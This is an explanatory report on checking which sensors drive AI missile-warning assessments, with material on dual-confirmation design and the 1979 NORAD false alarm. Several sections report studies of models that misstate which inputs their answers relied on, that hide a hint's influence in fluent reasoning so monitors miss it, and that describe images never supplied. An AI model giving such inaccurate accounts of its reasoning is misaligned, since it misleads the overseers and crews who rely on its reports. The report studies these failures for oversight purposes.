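*Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) reports that earlier camera-lidar models for driving relied mainly on lidar and missed objects that only the camera could find, such as distant ones. In camera-radar models, the camera can dominate instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that disturbing the camera data badly damaged the fused output, while disturbing the radar data generally did less harm. It attributes the difference partly to how these models filter and weight sparse radar data before combining them with the images. A warning model that gave radar so little influence might withstand a faulty radar well, but a sound radar track would also do little to confirm an attack.

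*Causal Mode Multiplexer* (2024), a study of pedestrian detectors that combine an ordinary colour camera with a thermal one, comes closest to a planted test with an infrared sensor. The detectors missed a firefighter who was clearly visible in the colour image but whose heat-insulating clothing hid the body's warmth from the thermal camera. The paper attributes the failure to a bias in the training data, from which the detectors had learned to treat a missing heat signature as a sign that nobody was there. It also introduces a set of test images in which people are visible in colour but not in thermal.

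Training on simulated missile attacks could produce the same bias. If every attack in the training data has a bright plume, a model can learn that no plume means no attack, however clear the radar track is. To expose this bias, engineers would need test cases in which only one of the two sensors detects the missile.

### Military target recognition

There is no known public test of sensor attribution on a model that fuses radar and infrared data, for missiles or any other target. The nearest public military work is a doctoral project funded by the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable Heterogeneous Fusion Performance for Target Tracking* (Vakil, 2025) compares more than 30 models that track vehicles with cameras, passive radio receivers, microphones and seismic sensors. The radio receivers pick up signals without transmitting any, so they are not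 radars.

The vehicles in the recordings try to escape detection. In one scenario, a vehicle drives into a garage and an identical one drives out, and the model has to recognise the switch. Several explanation methods showed that the models relied mainly on the camera. Heatmaps of the network's activity suggested that the radio data mattered mostly when the vehicle was behind trees or inside the garage, or when a similar vehicle was in view. Vakil acknowledges that such heatmaps need human interpretation, which may be subjective.

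Nobody had built a known sensor reliance into these models, but the garage provides a partial check. A camera outside cannot detect a vehicle behind a wall, so an explanation that credits its current images with revealing the vehicle must be wrong. Similarly, radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon, so an explanation must credit any detection at that stage to another sensor.

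Other public research on military targets does not compare sensors. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) uses Shapley values to explain how models recognise vehicles in radar images, but it divides the credit among the vehicle, its shadow and the background within a single image. It also has the problem of stand-ins, since neither zeros nor noise reliably brought the model's score to zero. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* (2024) combines thermal, optical and radar data to classify drones. Each sensor has its own trained network, and the fused model uses the intermediate outputs of all three. Researchers could use a similar design for planted tests without secret data.

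### A planted test for dual confirmation

The perfect scores of InterSHAP and CMA may not carry over to radar and infrared, because the tests used independent inputs and a question with only one right answer. Some methods favoured one modality whatever the model did, and this failure is more likely to carry over, because radar tracks and infrared images differ in format at least as much as text and pictures do. The driving results also show that an attribution averaged over a test set can be wrong for a particular distance, direction or object.

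A method that always names the dominant sensor would not tell a crew whether the other sensor was also enough for an alert. A more useful test would train three models on simulated radar and infrared data, each with different labels. The first model's labels would count a case as an attack if either sensor's evidence passed a threshold, the second's if both did, and the third's if radar did. The training data would need many cases in which the sensors disagree, since the labels differ only there, and the researchers would have to confirm that each model had learned its rule on those cases. They would then give all three models the same attack, clearly detected by both sensors, and all three would issue an alert. An attribution method would pass if it showed that either sensor was enough for the first model, the second needed both, and the third needed only radar. A method that reports percentage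 shares could identify the third model but would probably give an even split for the other two.

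## Asking the model which sensors it relied on

Some models produce text as well as a verdict, so a crew could ask one which sensors its assessment relied on. An officer with minutes to decide might prefer a sentence to a table of scores. Suppose the model writes, "Radar and infrared each support this assessment on their own." An analyst can test this claim by running the model once without infrared data and once without radar data. If either run returns "no attack", the claim is false. Before any radar data arrive, the model might write that radar would not change its assessment, and the analyst can test that by adding the radar data when they come in. A vaguer statement, such as "based mainly on radar", cannot be tested this way because it does not imply a particular verdict for any run.

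Javadov and colleagues ran both kinds of test on ten models that take images and text: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They used four tasks:

- **Films:** name a film's genres from its plot summary and its poster (300 films).
- **Functions:** decide whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither from its formula and its graph (384 functions).
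- **Networks:** calculate the maximum flow through a network from a table of capacities and a drawing (128 networks).
- **Driving:** answer a multiple-choice question about a road scene from six camera views, split into two sets of three (55 questions).

A plot summary and a poster often give different clues, but in the function and network tasks, each input contains everything needed for the answer. Those tasks are therefore the closest match to an attack that both sensors clearly detect.

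### Predicting what a missing input would change

In the first test, the model answered using one input, predicted its answer with both inputs, and reported whether the first input was sufficient. The researchers then supplied both inputs and compared the answers. The test covered 80 settings, which combined ten models, four tasks and two choices of input. In 78 settings, answers changed more often than the models had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed.

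The table gives the median for each task. The last column, which covers only the open-weight models, shows how many answers changed when the only difference was a request for a self-report added to the prompt.

| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Change from the request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 9.6% | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Networks | 0.0% | 34.4% | 17.4% |
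| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% | 19.0% |

The 70.1 percent for films partly reflects unstable answers, because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, and the models often did so when only the prompt was different. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the information in the restored input from the model's sensitivity to any change in what it receives. They also checked whether the gap between actual and predicted change remained under fairer comparisons. When they used the same plain prompt before and after restoring the input, the open-weight models still changed 60.6 percent of film answers and about 26 percent of network and driving answers. When they treated two genre lists as the same if at least three quarters of their combined genres appeared in both, actual change on films was 62.9 percent and predicted change was 6.5 percent.

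The models seldom output a warning that their one input was insufficient. The median rate was 11.6 percent of cases on films and 16.5 percent on driving, and warnings were almost absent on functions and networks. On films, the answer changed after 77.6 percent of the warnings, compared with about 70 percent expected if the warnings had been placed at random. Javadov and colleagues describe the warnings as precise because of the 77.6 percent figure. The warnings covered a median of 13.9 percent of the answers that changed on films, 58.6 percent on driving and none on functions or networks.

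The prompt may have encouraged this. It told models to repeat their answer if the other input would add nothing, and called that the expected response. Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings on two of the larger models. Removing that sentence raised the predicted change on films from 10.3 to 32.0 percent, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the wording. The direction of the gap was more stable, as actual change exceeded predicted change in 52 of the 64 settings with new wordings, equalled it in eight and fell below it in four.

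Letting models reason before answering barely changed the median gap, which was 42.1 percentage points without reasoning and 40.9 with it. Only two small Gemma models gave enough usable results for this comparison.

### Stating which input was enough

In the second test, the model answered using both inputs and stated what it would have answered from each input alone. The researchers then ran it on each input alone and applied the four-outcome rule to both the stated and the actual answers. Adding up their pooled results for the ten models shows how often one input alone gave the same answer as both together.

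| Task | First input enough: stated / actual | Second input enough: stated / actual | Each enough alone: stated / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (plot, poster) | 77.4% / 45.1% | 36.9% / 36.5% | 28.6% / 19.6% |
| Functions (formula, graph) | 98.1% / 98.8% | 94.4% / 81.8% | 92.6% / 80.9% |
| Networks (table, drawing) | 94.8% / 83.3% | 91.4% / 60.4% | 88.3% / 54.6% |
| Driving (camera sets A, B) | 71.7% / 80.9% | 68.5% / 73.6% | 41.3% / 59.3% |

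The last column corresponds to dual confirmation. On networks, the models claimed dual confirmation in 88.3 percent of cases and it was true in 54.6 percent, so at least 38 percent of the claims were false. The same calculation gives at least 31 percent for films and at least 13 percent for functions.

The errors on functions and networks have a simple explanation. A formula and its graph contain the same information, so either is enough in principle. But the models did much better with formulas and tables than with pictures, so a picture alone was often not enough for them. A fusion model could make the same mistake with a clear radar track. It might answer that the track is enough, as a radar expert would, even though it would output "no attack" if given only the radar data.

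On films, the models' reports overstated how often the plot alone was enough but were roughly accurate for the poster. In 38.0 percent of film cases, neither input alone reproduced the joint answer, as in case B of the toy model, but their reports indicated this in only 14.3 percent.

In the driving task, by contrast, the models' answers understated how often each camera set was enough and tended to name just one. When an answer named one set, that set contained the view that human annotators had marked as decisive in 97.3 percent of cases, compared with 86.9 percent when the actual runs singled out one set. The answers were good at locating the evidence, but a model can name the right camera without having needed it. The task had 55 questions, so each one is worth 1.8 percentage points, and the decisive view faced forward in 48 of the 52 questions that had one. All six inputs were camera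 images, so the task provides little evidence about sensors that use different physical effects.

Javadov and colleagues also measured how often a statement was right about the case at hand, which these totals do not show. For the two small Gemma models, stated and actual outcomes agreed in about 42 percent of cases. Among the models' claims about whether a single input was enough, about 25 percent were wrong in stating that it was, and 8 percent were wrong in stating that it was not.

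### Why overstating sufficiency is the worse error

If a model understates sufficiency, a crew may treat case A as unconfirmed and lose time looking for support it already has, which matters when the whole flight takes less than thirty minutes. If the model overstates sufficiency, the crew may treat case B as dual confirmation and have no reason to check further. The safeguard then fails when neither sensor's evidence alone would justify reporting an attack, which is the situation it exists for.

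Overstated predictions are also dangerous early in a warning. At minute five, when only infrared data are available, a statement that radar would not change the assessment gives crews a reason not to wait for radar. Javadov and colleagues use the term "silent sufficiency failure" for cases where a model reports that its data are sufficient but the missing input then changes the answer.

### Whether written reasoning reveals the inputs

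Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a crew could read this reasoning instead of asking the model which sensors it relied on. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such reasoning shows which modality drove the answer. They gave models mathematics problems contained entirely in an image, then added a line of text suggesting a wrong answer. Most types of these hints shifted the models' answers. A second model read the reasoning and judged whether the first had relied on the text or the image.

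This was hardest with models trained to reason at length. Their reasoning mentioned the hint more often than that of other models, so a reader who knew to look for a hint could often find its influence. But it also worked the hinted answer into a fluent argument, which readers asked only about text and image often mistook for a genuine reading of the diagram. The hint's influence was easier to detect in the shorter reasoning of ordinary models, which tended to contradict the picture. An officer checking a fused assessment would, like the readers asked only about text and image, not know what to look for.

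Whether a model discloses what influenced its answer also depends on how the information arrives. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in data returned by a software tool, and the tool data was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to follow it. All 15 models stated it less often for tool data than for the user's message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points, and less often for raw material than for a summary. Sensor data would reach a model as raw data from software, the combination with the least disclosure. However, a model might mention a radar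 track more readily than a user's politics, because the track is legitimate evidence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming an input such as a hint, and points out that it can also name a hint that had no influence. A more direct test is to remove the reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) did this with driving models that write an explanation and then plan a path. Removing the explanation barely affected plan quality, while removing data about the car's own motion and its navigation made the plans much worse.

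A model can even describe data it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time, and instructions common in benchmark tests raised the rate to 90 to 100 percent for most models. The same thing happened when an upload failed, and nothing in the text showed that the image was missing. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have since overtaken both. If a radar feed dropped out, a model with this fault could describe a radar track that did not exist, and a crew reading the description would count it as the second confirmation.

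A model's explanations of its own answers carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each would answer in a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. The explanations eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer.

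But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations made people's predictions more accurate but also made people more confident, which does harm when an explanation is misleading.

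### A language layer on top of a fusion model

Except for the driving models that plan a path, the models in these studies are general-purpose models that use the same network to process the data and write the explanation. A warning system would more likely use a dedicated fusion model and a separate language model to describe the fusion model's output.

In *SCORE-LM*, Mallick and Choi (2026) built a system of this kind to diagnose faults in car radars. A small classifier scores the radar signal for vibration, misalignment, blockage and a degraded receiver. The language model receives only those four scores and a question, and writes maintenance advice. With its trained adjustments, it named the correct fault in 62 of 75 answers, compared with 45 without them. Mallick and Choi warn that such a model can correctly report a blockage and still invent details that nobody measured, such as a complete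 absence of echoes.

A language layer therefore has no direct access to the fusion model's reasons. If it receives only the fused score, it has no basis for what it writes about radar. If it also receives a separate assessment from each sensor, it can report them, but it may still misstate them, as the language models did when they wrote reports from Kamalov's attribution tables. Javadov and colleagues' test can still be used on such a design, because an analyst can compare a statement with the fusion model's behaviour regardless of which program wrote it. The percentages they found do not apply.

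Training can make such statements more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints and trained models to predict how removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the result exactly in 83.4 percent of cases, and a trained Llama-3.1-8B did so in 58.1 percent. Without this training, Qwen3-8B did so in 8.9 percent. It predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although about half the answers changed, which is the same bias towards "no change" that Javadov and colleagues found.

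Li and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage to privileged access, meaning a model can use information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at predicting other models'. A separate language layer is not a copy of the fusion model, so it would be in Llama's position at best.

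Engineers could train the layer in the same way, on thousands of cases where they had removed radar or infrared and recorded the new verdict. Its statements would then be predictions of how removing either sensor would change the verdict. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings such statements always need checking against more rigorous methods, including direct experiments on the model.

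## Fusion designs that keep a separate verdict for each sensor

Engineers can build a system that logs each sensor's own verdict before fusion. The log would then show whether radar alone supported an attack assessment, so nobody would have to estimate this from the fused verdict. Richter and Tom call software of this kind "dual algorithms".

### Two chains, two thresholds and one rule

For radar and infrared, the system would work as follows:

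1. The infrared chain receives only satellite data, and the radar chain receives only radar data. Neither receives the other's detections, scores or alerts.
2. Each chain calculates its own log-odds of an attack from fixed starting odds and compares the result with its own threshold, which the designers set in advance.
3. Each chain records the time and its verdict: "attack", "no attack" or "no data". "No data" means that the sensor is down or the missile is not yet in view.
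4. If both verdicts are "attack", another program checks whether the infrared launch point and time match the radar track.
5. The system reports dual confirmation only if both verdicts are "attack" and the data match.
6. A fused model processes all the data and displays its score as advice. The score cannot create or cancel a confirmation.

The separation has to cover indirect sharing too. An infrared report can direct a radar's search without affecting the radar verdict, as long as the radar chain applies the same threshold everywhere. If the software adds 2 to the radar score in the area the infrared report identified, the radar score in case B rises from −1 to 1. Radar then appears to confirm an attack, but part of its score comes from infrared evidence.

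With both thresholds at 0, the system would confirm only case A of the toy model. In cases B, C and D the fused score would still be above 0, but the crew would see it only as advice.

An auditor can test whether the verdicts are separate by corrupting the radar data and checking that the infrared verdict does not change. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) provide software for a similar purpose in driving in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. Its 94 routines insert labelled faults into camera, lidar and radar data. They point out that fusion methods built to tolerate a degraded sensor can hide the fault without identifying which sensor is faulty.

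### A separate chain and a masked model

A separate infrared chain shows what the infrared data support, whereas hiding the radar data from a jointly trained model shows what that model does without radar. The two results can differ greatly, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tested driving models on cameras alone.

The infrared chain has no radar channel, so it needs no stand-in for radar data, and retraining the fused model cannot change the infrared verdict. If engineers retrained the infrared chain itself, they would test its accuracy on infrared data alone. Those tests could reveal that a new version had become worse at recognising attacks, which accuracy tests of a fused model can miss.

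However, a separate chain does not explain the fused score. To learn how the fused model uses infrared, an auditor still has to mask the radar, and can then compare the two results.

| Infrared chain | Fused model without radar | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | The infrared data support an attack, and the fused model responds to them |
| Attack | No attack | The fused model gives infrared too little weight, or the stand-in counted against an attack |
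| No attack | Attack | The fused model accepts weaker infrared evidence, or the stand-in counted towards an attack |

### What requiring both verdicts costs

Keep the earlier false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 for each sensor, with unrelated errors, and suppose that each chain detects 95 percent of attacks. *Joint Detection Algorithm for Multiple Cognitive Users in Spectrum Sensing* (2023), which concerns radio receivers that check whether a channel is in use, gives the formulas for a rule that requires every detector to agree. For two chains they are:

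joint false-alarm rate = 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 1,000,000

joint detection rate = 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent

The rule makes false alarms a thousand times rarer, but it nearly doubles the share of missed attacks, from 5 to 9.75 percent. Accepting an alert from either chain detects 99.75 percent of attacks but raises the false alarm rate to about 1 in 500 occasions.

The loss can be much larger with weaker detectors. In Cao and colleagues' driving data, the lidar detector found 60.2 percent of objects, but only 37.8 percent were found by both the lidar and camera detectors.

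### The case for full fusion

The strongest argument for fusing all the sensors' data is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics. It identifies the rule that detects the most attacks for a given false-alarm rate. The rule is to divide the probability of all the data under an attack by their probability without one, and issue an alert if the ratio is high enough. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) applies the lemma to yes-or-no reports from several sensors, but the lemma also holds for their full readings.

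Reducing each reading to a yes or no discards information. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) cites four studies in which combining fuller readings worked better than combining votes, but required sending more data over better communication channels.

To calculate the advantage in a simple case, suppose each sensor's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 without an attack and on 4.74 with one. A threshold of 3.09 gives each chain the error rates above. The best fused rule adds the two readings and applies one threshold to the sum.

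| Rule | False alarms | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| One chain alone | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| Both chains must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90.25% |
| Fused rule with the same false-alarm rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 97.4% |
| Both must agree, with lower thresholds | 1 in 10,000 | 98.4% |

The fused rule misses 2.6 percent of attacks instead of 9.75 percent. Designers can recover the lost detections by lowering both thresholds, as in the last row, but each chain would then raise a false alarm on 1 in 100 occasions, so each confirmation would be weaker evidence of an attack.

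When the fused rule issues an alert that the two chains do not both support, at least one sensor's evidence is below its own threshold. Some of these alerts resemble case B, where two inconclusive detections together make an attack 98 percent probable. Losing such cases is a real drawback, and displaying the fused score as advice only partly makes up for it, because the score can prompt a crew to look for more evidence but does not count as confirmation.

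The lemma assumes that designers know how often each reading occurs when there is no attack. Suppose a fire unlike any in the training data produces an infrared reading of 7 on a night when radar detects nothing unusual. The fused rule's threshold for the sum is 6.72, so it issues a false alert 61 percent of the time. Both chains report an attack only if radar also makes an error, which happens 1 time in 1,000. Requiring both chains to agree means missing some attacks, but it limits the damage when a single sensor behaves unexpectedly.

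### Errors that both chains make

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the sensors' errors are unrelated. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same assumption in proposing that cars have two independent sensing subsystems instead of one combined channel. In driving, the main aim is to avoid missing an obstacle, so either subsystem can trigger a reaction. Dual phenomenology relies on the same assumption to prevent false alarms.

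Independence would also make the system far easier to test. Showing with 95 percent confidence that false alarms are rarer than 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million quiet occasions with no false alarm. If the two chains are independent, it is enough to show that each one's rate is below 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 occasions per chain. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) makes this argument for cars. Under the paper's most favourable assumptions, its formula reduces the test data needed for two independent subsystems by a factor of about 28,700.

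They then tested whether neural networks make independent errors by training networks to classify simple images and varying the training data, design and starting weights. Even the errors of the most diverse networks had a correlation of almost 0.6. Training that penalised shared errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively but still did not achieve the full reduction in test data.

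For two chains with the same false-alarm rate p and a correlation r between their false alarms, the joint rate is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each sensor has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.6 between their errors raises the rate of joint false alarms from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 1,700. Radar and infrared errors should be much less correlated than those of networks that classify the same images, but even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint false alarms 11 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

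*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) therefore relies on the weaker condition that joint errors are at most c times as common as independence would predict. It argues that radar and cameras fail for different reasons, because irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar and bad weather affects cameras. If c were 10 for the two warning chains, the joint false-alarm rate would be at most 1 in 100,000. Confirming that directly would take about 300,000 quiet occasions without a joint false alarm.

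Chains with separate inputs can still share a clock, a power supply, a communications link or the simulator that produced their training data. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) allows developers to set a separate test target for each channel, but only if they analyse and document such dependencies. One of its two statistical models accounts for sensor errors that coincide more often than they would by chance.

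### Contributions that add up to the verdict

Four designs published in 2026 keep some account of each input within a fused system. They were developed for medicine, hearing aids, general classification tasks and driving.

In *CERD*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that diagnoses brain disorders and reports each modality's share of the verdict. The model reconstructs any missing modality from the others and marks each modality's data as observed or generated. It mixes the modalities, then makes one prediction from all of them, one for each modality and one for each pair. The final probability is a weighted average of these predictions, with less weight for those that are uncertain or rely on generated data. The model divides each prediction's part of the total equally among the modalities behind it.

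On Alzheimer's data from 2,116 people, the model was right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for the best of six other methods. When Wan and colleagues hid the genetic data and let the model reconstruct them, the share of the decision attributed to genetics fell from 27.5 to 16.8 percent. The model still credited genetics without any real genetic data, but the marker identifies that share as based on reconstructed data. In a warning system at minute five, an auditor could use the marker to see that the "radar" share came from data the model had generated from infrared.

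The prediction for each modality uses features that already contain information from the others, so the shares are not single-sensor verdicts. They also cannot be negative. For example, four equally weighted predictions might put the probability of an attack at 95 percent from the radar features, 5 percent from the infrared features, and 90 percent from each of the two that use both. The average would be 70 percent, and infrared would receive 34 percent of the credit even though its own prediction was against an attack.

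Wan and colleagues compared CERD's shares with Shapley values from two other models trained on the same data, and all three ranked the same modality first. This suggests the ranking fits the data, but their Shapley values cannot show what CERD itself relied on.

### Making each input earn its credit

Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *MERIT*, tried to stop a model from relying on an easy input instead of the one that matters. Their model works out which of four talkers a person is listening to, so that a hearing aid can amplify that voice. It receives brain signals from an electroencephalogram (EEG), eye and head movements, and two streams of camera data. People tend to look at the person they are listening to, so a model can do well by following their gaze, but it will fail when they look elsewhere.

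Alavi and Williamson measured each input's contribution by shuffling all 32 combinations of the five inputs between test cases and calculating Shapley values from the accuracies. With EEG alone, the model was right 69.2 percent of the time, and EEG contributed 39.7 percentage points. With all five inputs, accuracy rose to 81.7 percent, but EEG's contribution fell to 22.2 points, while the camera's view of what the person was looking at contributed 28.7.

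Alavi and Williamson conclude that the extra inputs let the model rely less on brain signals. Some of the fall in the EEG's credit could occur even if the model used the EEG exactly as before, because Shapley values divide credit among inputs that provide overlapping evidence. In case A, radar would get full credit for the alert if it were the only sensor, but only half once infrared was added.

They then added a training penalty for any input whose removal worsened the decision too little. The penalty did not raise the EEG's credit, which went from 22.2 to 21.7 points, and from 22.3 to 16.0 when training also hid inputs at random. In an earlier version of the experiment, saving the training snapshot with the best credit instead of the best accuracy raised the EEG's credit slightly, from 10.4 to 11.8 points.

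Restricting the design worked better against another shortcut. An existing model could pick the right talker 49.9 percent of the time from differences in the sound recordings, and shuffling the EEG never changed its choice. Alavi and Williamson replaced its scoring formula with one that gives every talker the same score if the processed EEG signal is constant, so the model can no longer pick a talker from the sound alone by making that signal constant.

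An auditor could use credit figures like these to see that a new version of a warning model relies less on radar than the old one. The figures are averages over a test set, so they cannot show whether radar supported a particular alert.

### Uncertainty for each sensor

Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, gives each modality its own output, calculated before fusion. The output is an amount of evidence for each possible answer. With two possible answers, the formulas are:

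probability of attack = (evidence for attack + 1) / (total evidence + 2)

vacuity = 2 / (total evidence + 2)

Vacuity measures lack of evidence. A sensor with 18 units of evidence for an attack and none against gives a probability of 95 percent and a vacuity of 0.1. A missing sensor gives a probability of 50 percent and a vacuity of 1. The model combines the outputs using Dempster's rule, a formula for pooling evidence. Under this rule, a missing sensor has no effect on the result.

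Moayedikia then uses conformal inference to turn the result into a set of answers that should include the right one 90 percent of the time. The method sets a separate threshold for each combination of available modalities. In a test with images and recordings of digits, sets built with a single shared threshold included the right digit 89.3 percent of the time when both modalities were available, but only 66.7 percent when one was missing. Separate thresholds achieved about 89 percent either way, with no measurable loss of accuracy, but the sets were larger, averaging 5.65 of the ten digits instead of 1.79. In a test with only two possible answers, at least 72 percent of the sets contained both, which would mean "undecided" to a warning crew.

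Of the three designs so far, this one comes closest to giving separate verdicts, because radar data never enter the infrared output. An auditor could read each sensor's probability and vacuity for a single alert. Both are needed because vacuity is low whenever there is plenty of evidence, even if that evidence is against an attack. Moayedikia's experiments tested only the combined vacuity for each set of available modalities, so they do not show how reliable the separate figures are.

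The combined result can also count the same evidence twice. The model has an output for the fused data as well as one for each sensor, and Dempster's rule treats these outputs as independent sources. If only infrared is available, and the infrared and fused outputs each assign 18 units of evidence to an attack, the rule combines them into 198 units. The probability of an attack rises from 95 to 99.5 percent and vacuity falls from 0.1 to 0.01, although no second sensor has supplied any data.

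### Records that carry their sources

*Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of double counting in a driving system. The system runs separate camera, lidar and radar detectors alongside one that fuses camera and lidar data. A program with fixed rules places the detections on a common map, matches those of the same object and merges them into one record. The record contains the object's position, speed and type, the sensors that detected it, its merge history, and a flag for unresolved disagreement.

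The program uses this history to decide how to combine estimates. If two independent position estimates each have a variance of 1, averaging them gives a variance of 0.5. But if one came from lidar and the other from the detector that already used the same lidar data, a variance of 0.5 would make the position seem more certain than it is. In that case, the program uses covariance intersection, a more conservative formula, which leaves the variance at 1 in this example.

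On the nuScenes driving data, this program cut the share of detections that were duplicates from 25 to 0.7 percent and raised the sensors' agreement on objects' main attributes from 75 to 98 percent. Liu and colleagues designed it to remove duplicates and conflicts, so these figures do not show that the merged values were correct. Detection accuracy, which is better evidence, rose from 58.0 to 70.9, close to the 71.7 of the best fully fused model they tested.

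A similar record for missile warning would let an auditor trace an alert to its sources. It could stop a crew from counting an infrared detection and a fused detection based on the same infrared data as two confirmations. Engineers would also have to store each chain's own score and verdict, because a list of sources shows only that radar and infrared both detected the object, not that either detection was strong enough to confirm an attack.

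## What a warning crew could check in the minutes available

In 1979 and 1980, American warning crews rejected several false reports of a Soviet attack, mainly by comparing computer displays with what the sensors were detecting. They had no learned fusion model or attribution software, but official reviews recorded what had failed and what each sensor showed, which is enough to work out what a perfectly accurate attribution would have reported.

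### Who assesses a warning, and how long they have

Warning data went to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes what happened when the data looked threatening or ambiguous. Duty officers at the four posts first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but none had taken place.

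Most warnings ended at the first level, the display conference. Between January 1979 and June 1980, crews held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, about two a week, for detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in that time. The congressional auditors' review, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), also counts the false alarm of 6 June 1980 as a threat assessment conference, but a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places it at a lower level.

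NORAD also told the other posts how confident it was. In the late 1970s, an assessment of medium or high confidence would have moved a threat assessment conference straight to a missile attack conference. But officers used "confidence" to mean different things. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile at the waters off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a White House memo written that morning, Odom (1979) describes hearing NORAD repeat, four or five minutes before the expected impact, that it had high confidence in the system. The radar had tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit. A radar can work perfectly and still track something that is not a missile. The "99 percent" from a fusion model has another meaning, because the model calculates it assuming that its input data are genuine.

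A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast leaves the least time, but even a 30-minute flight leaves little time for a decision. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes former defence secretary Robert Gates as saying the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

Today's crews must also deal with large numbers of real missiles. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes a Space Force officer whose teams handled more than 150 missiles fired towards Israel within hours in April 2024, and nearly 200 that October. For regional warning, the 2011 STRATCOM instruction requires an operator to take two separate actions before releasing a missile report, to prevent accidental reports. Hayes points out that a site commander may drop the second action in a crisis or war. Commanders might drop a slow attribution check then too.

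### November 1979: test data in the live system

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass missile attack, and the same false data appeared at the other command posts. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) gave President Carter the official explanation that a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive, software for testing the computers had somehow reached the live display. In a letter reporting on the investigation, NORAD's commander (Hartinger, 1980) left open whether a person or a computer was at fault, because engineers could not reproduce the failure.

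NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The sensors were working, but the infrared satellites showed no launches and the radars had no tracks. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, without NORAD's processing, and officers there noticed the conflict in less than 60 seconds. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that officers also contacted the radar sites, which reported no attack.

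Published accounts differ on how long the assessment took. Odom and colleagues say it took less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says test data entered the live system for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident there was no attack. By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war.

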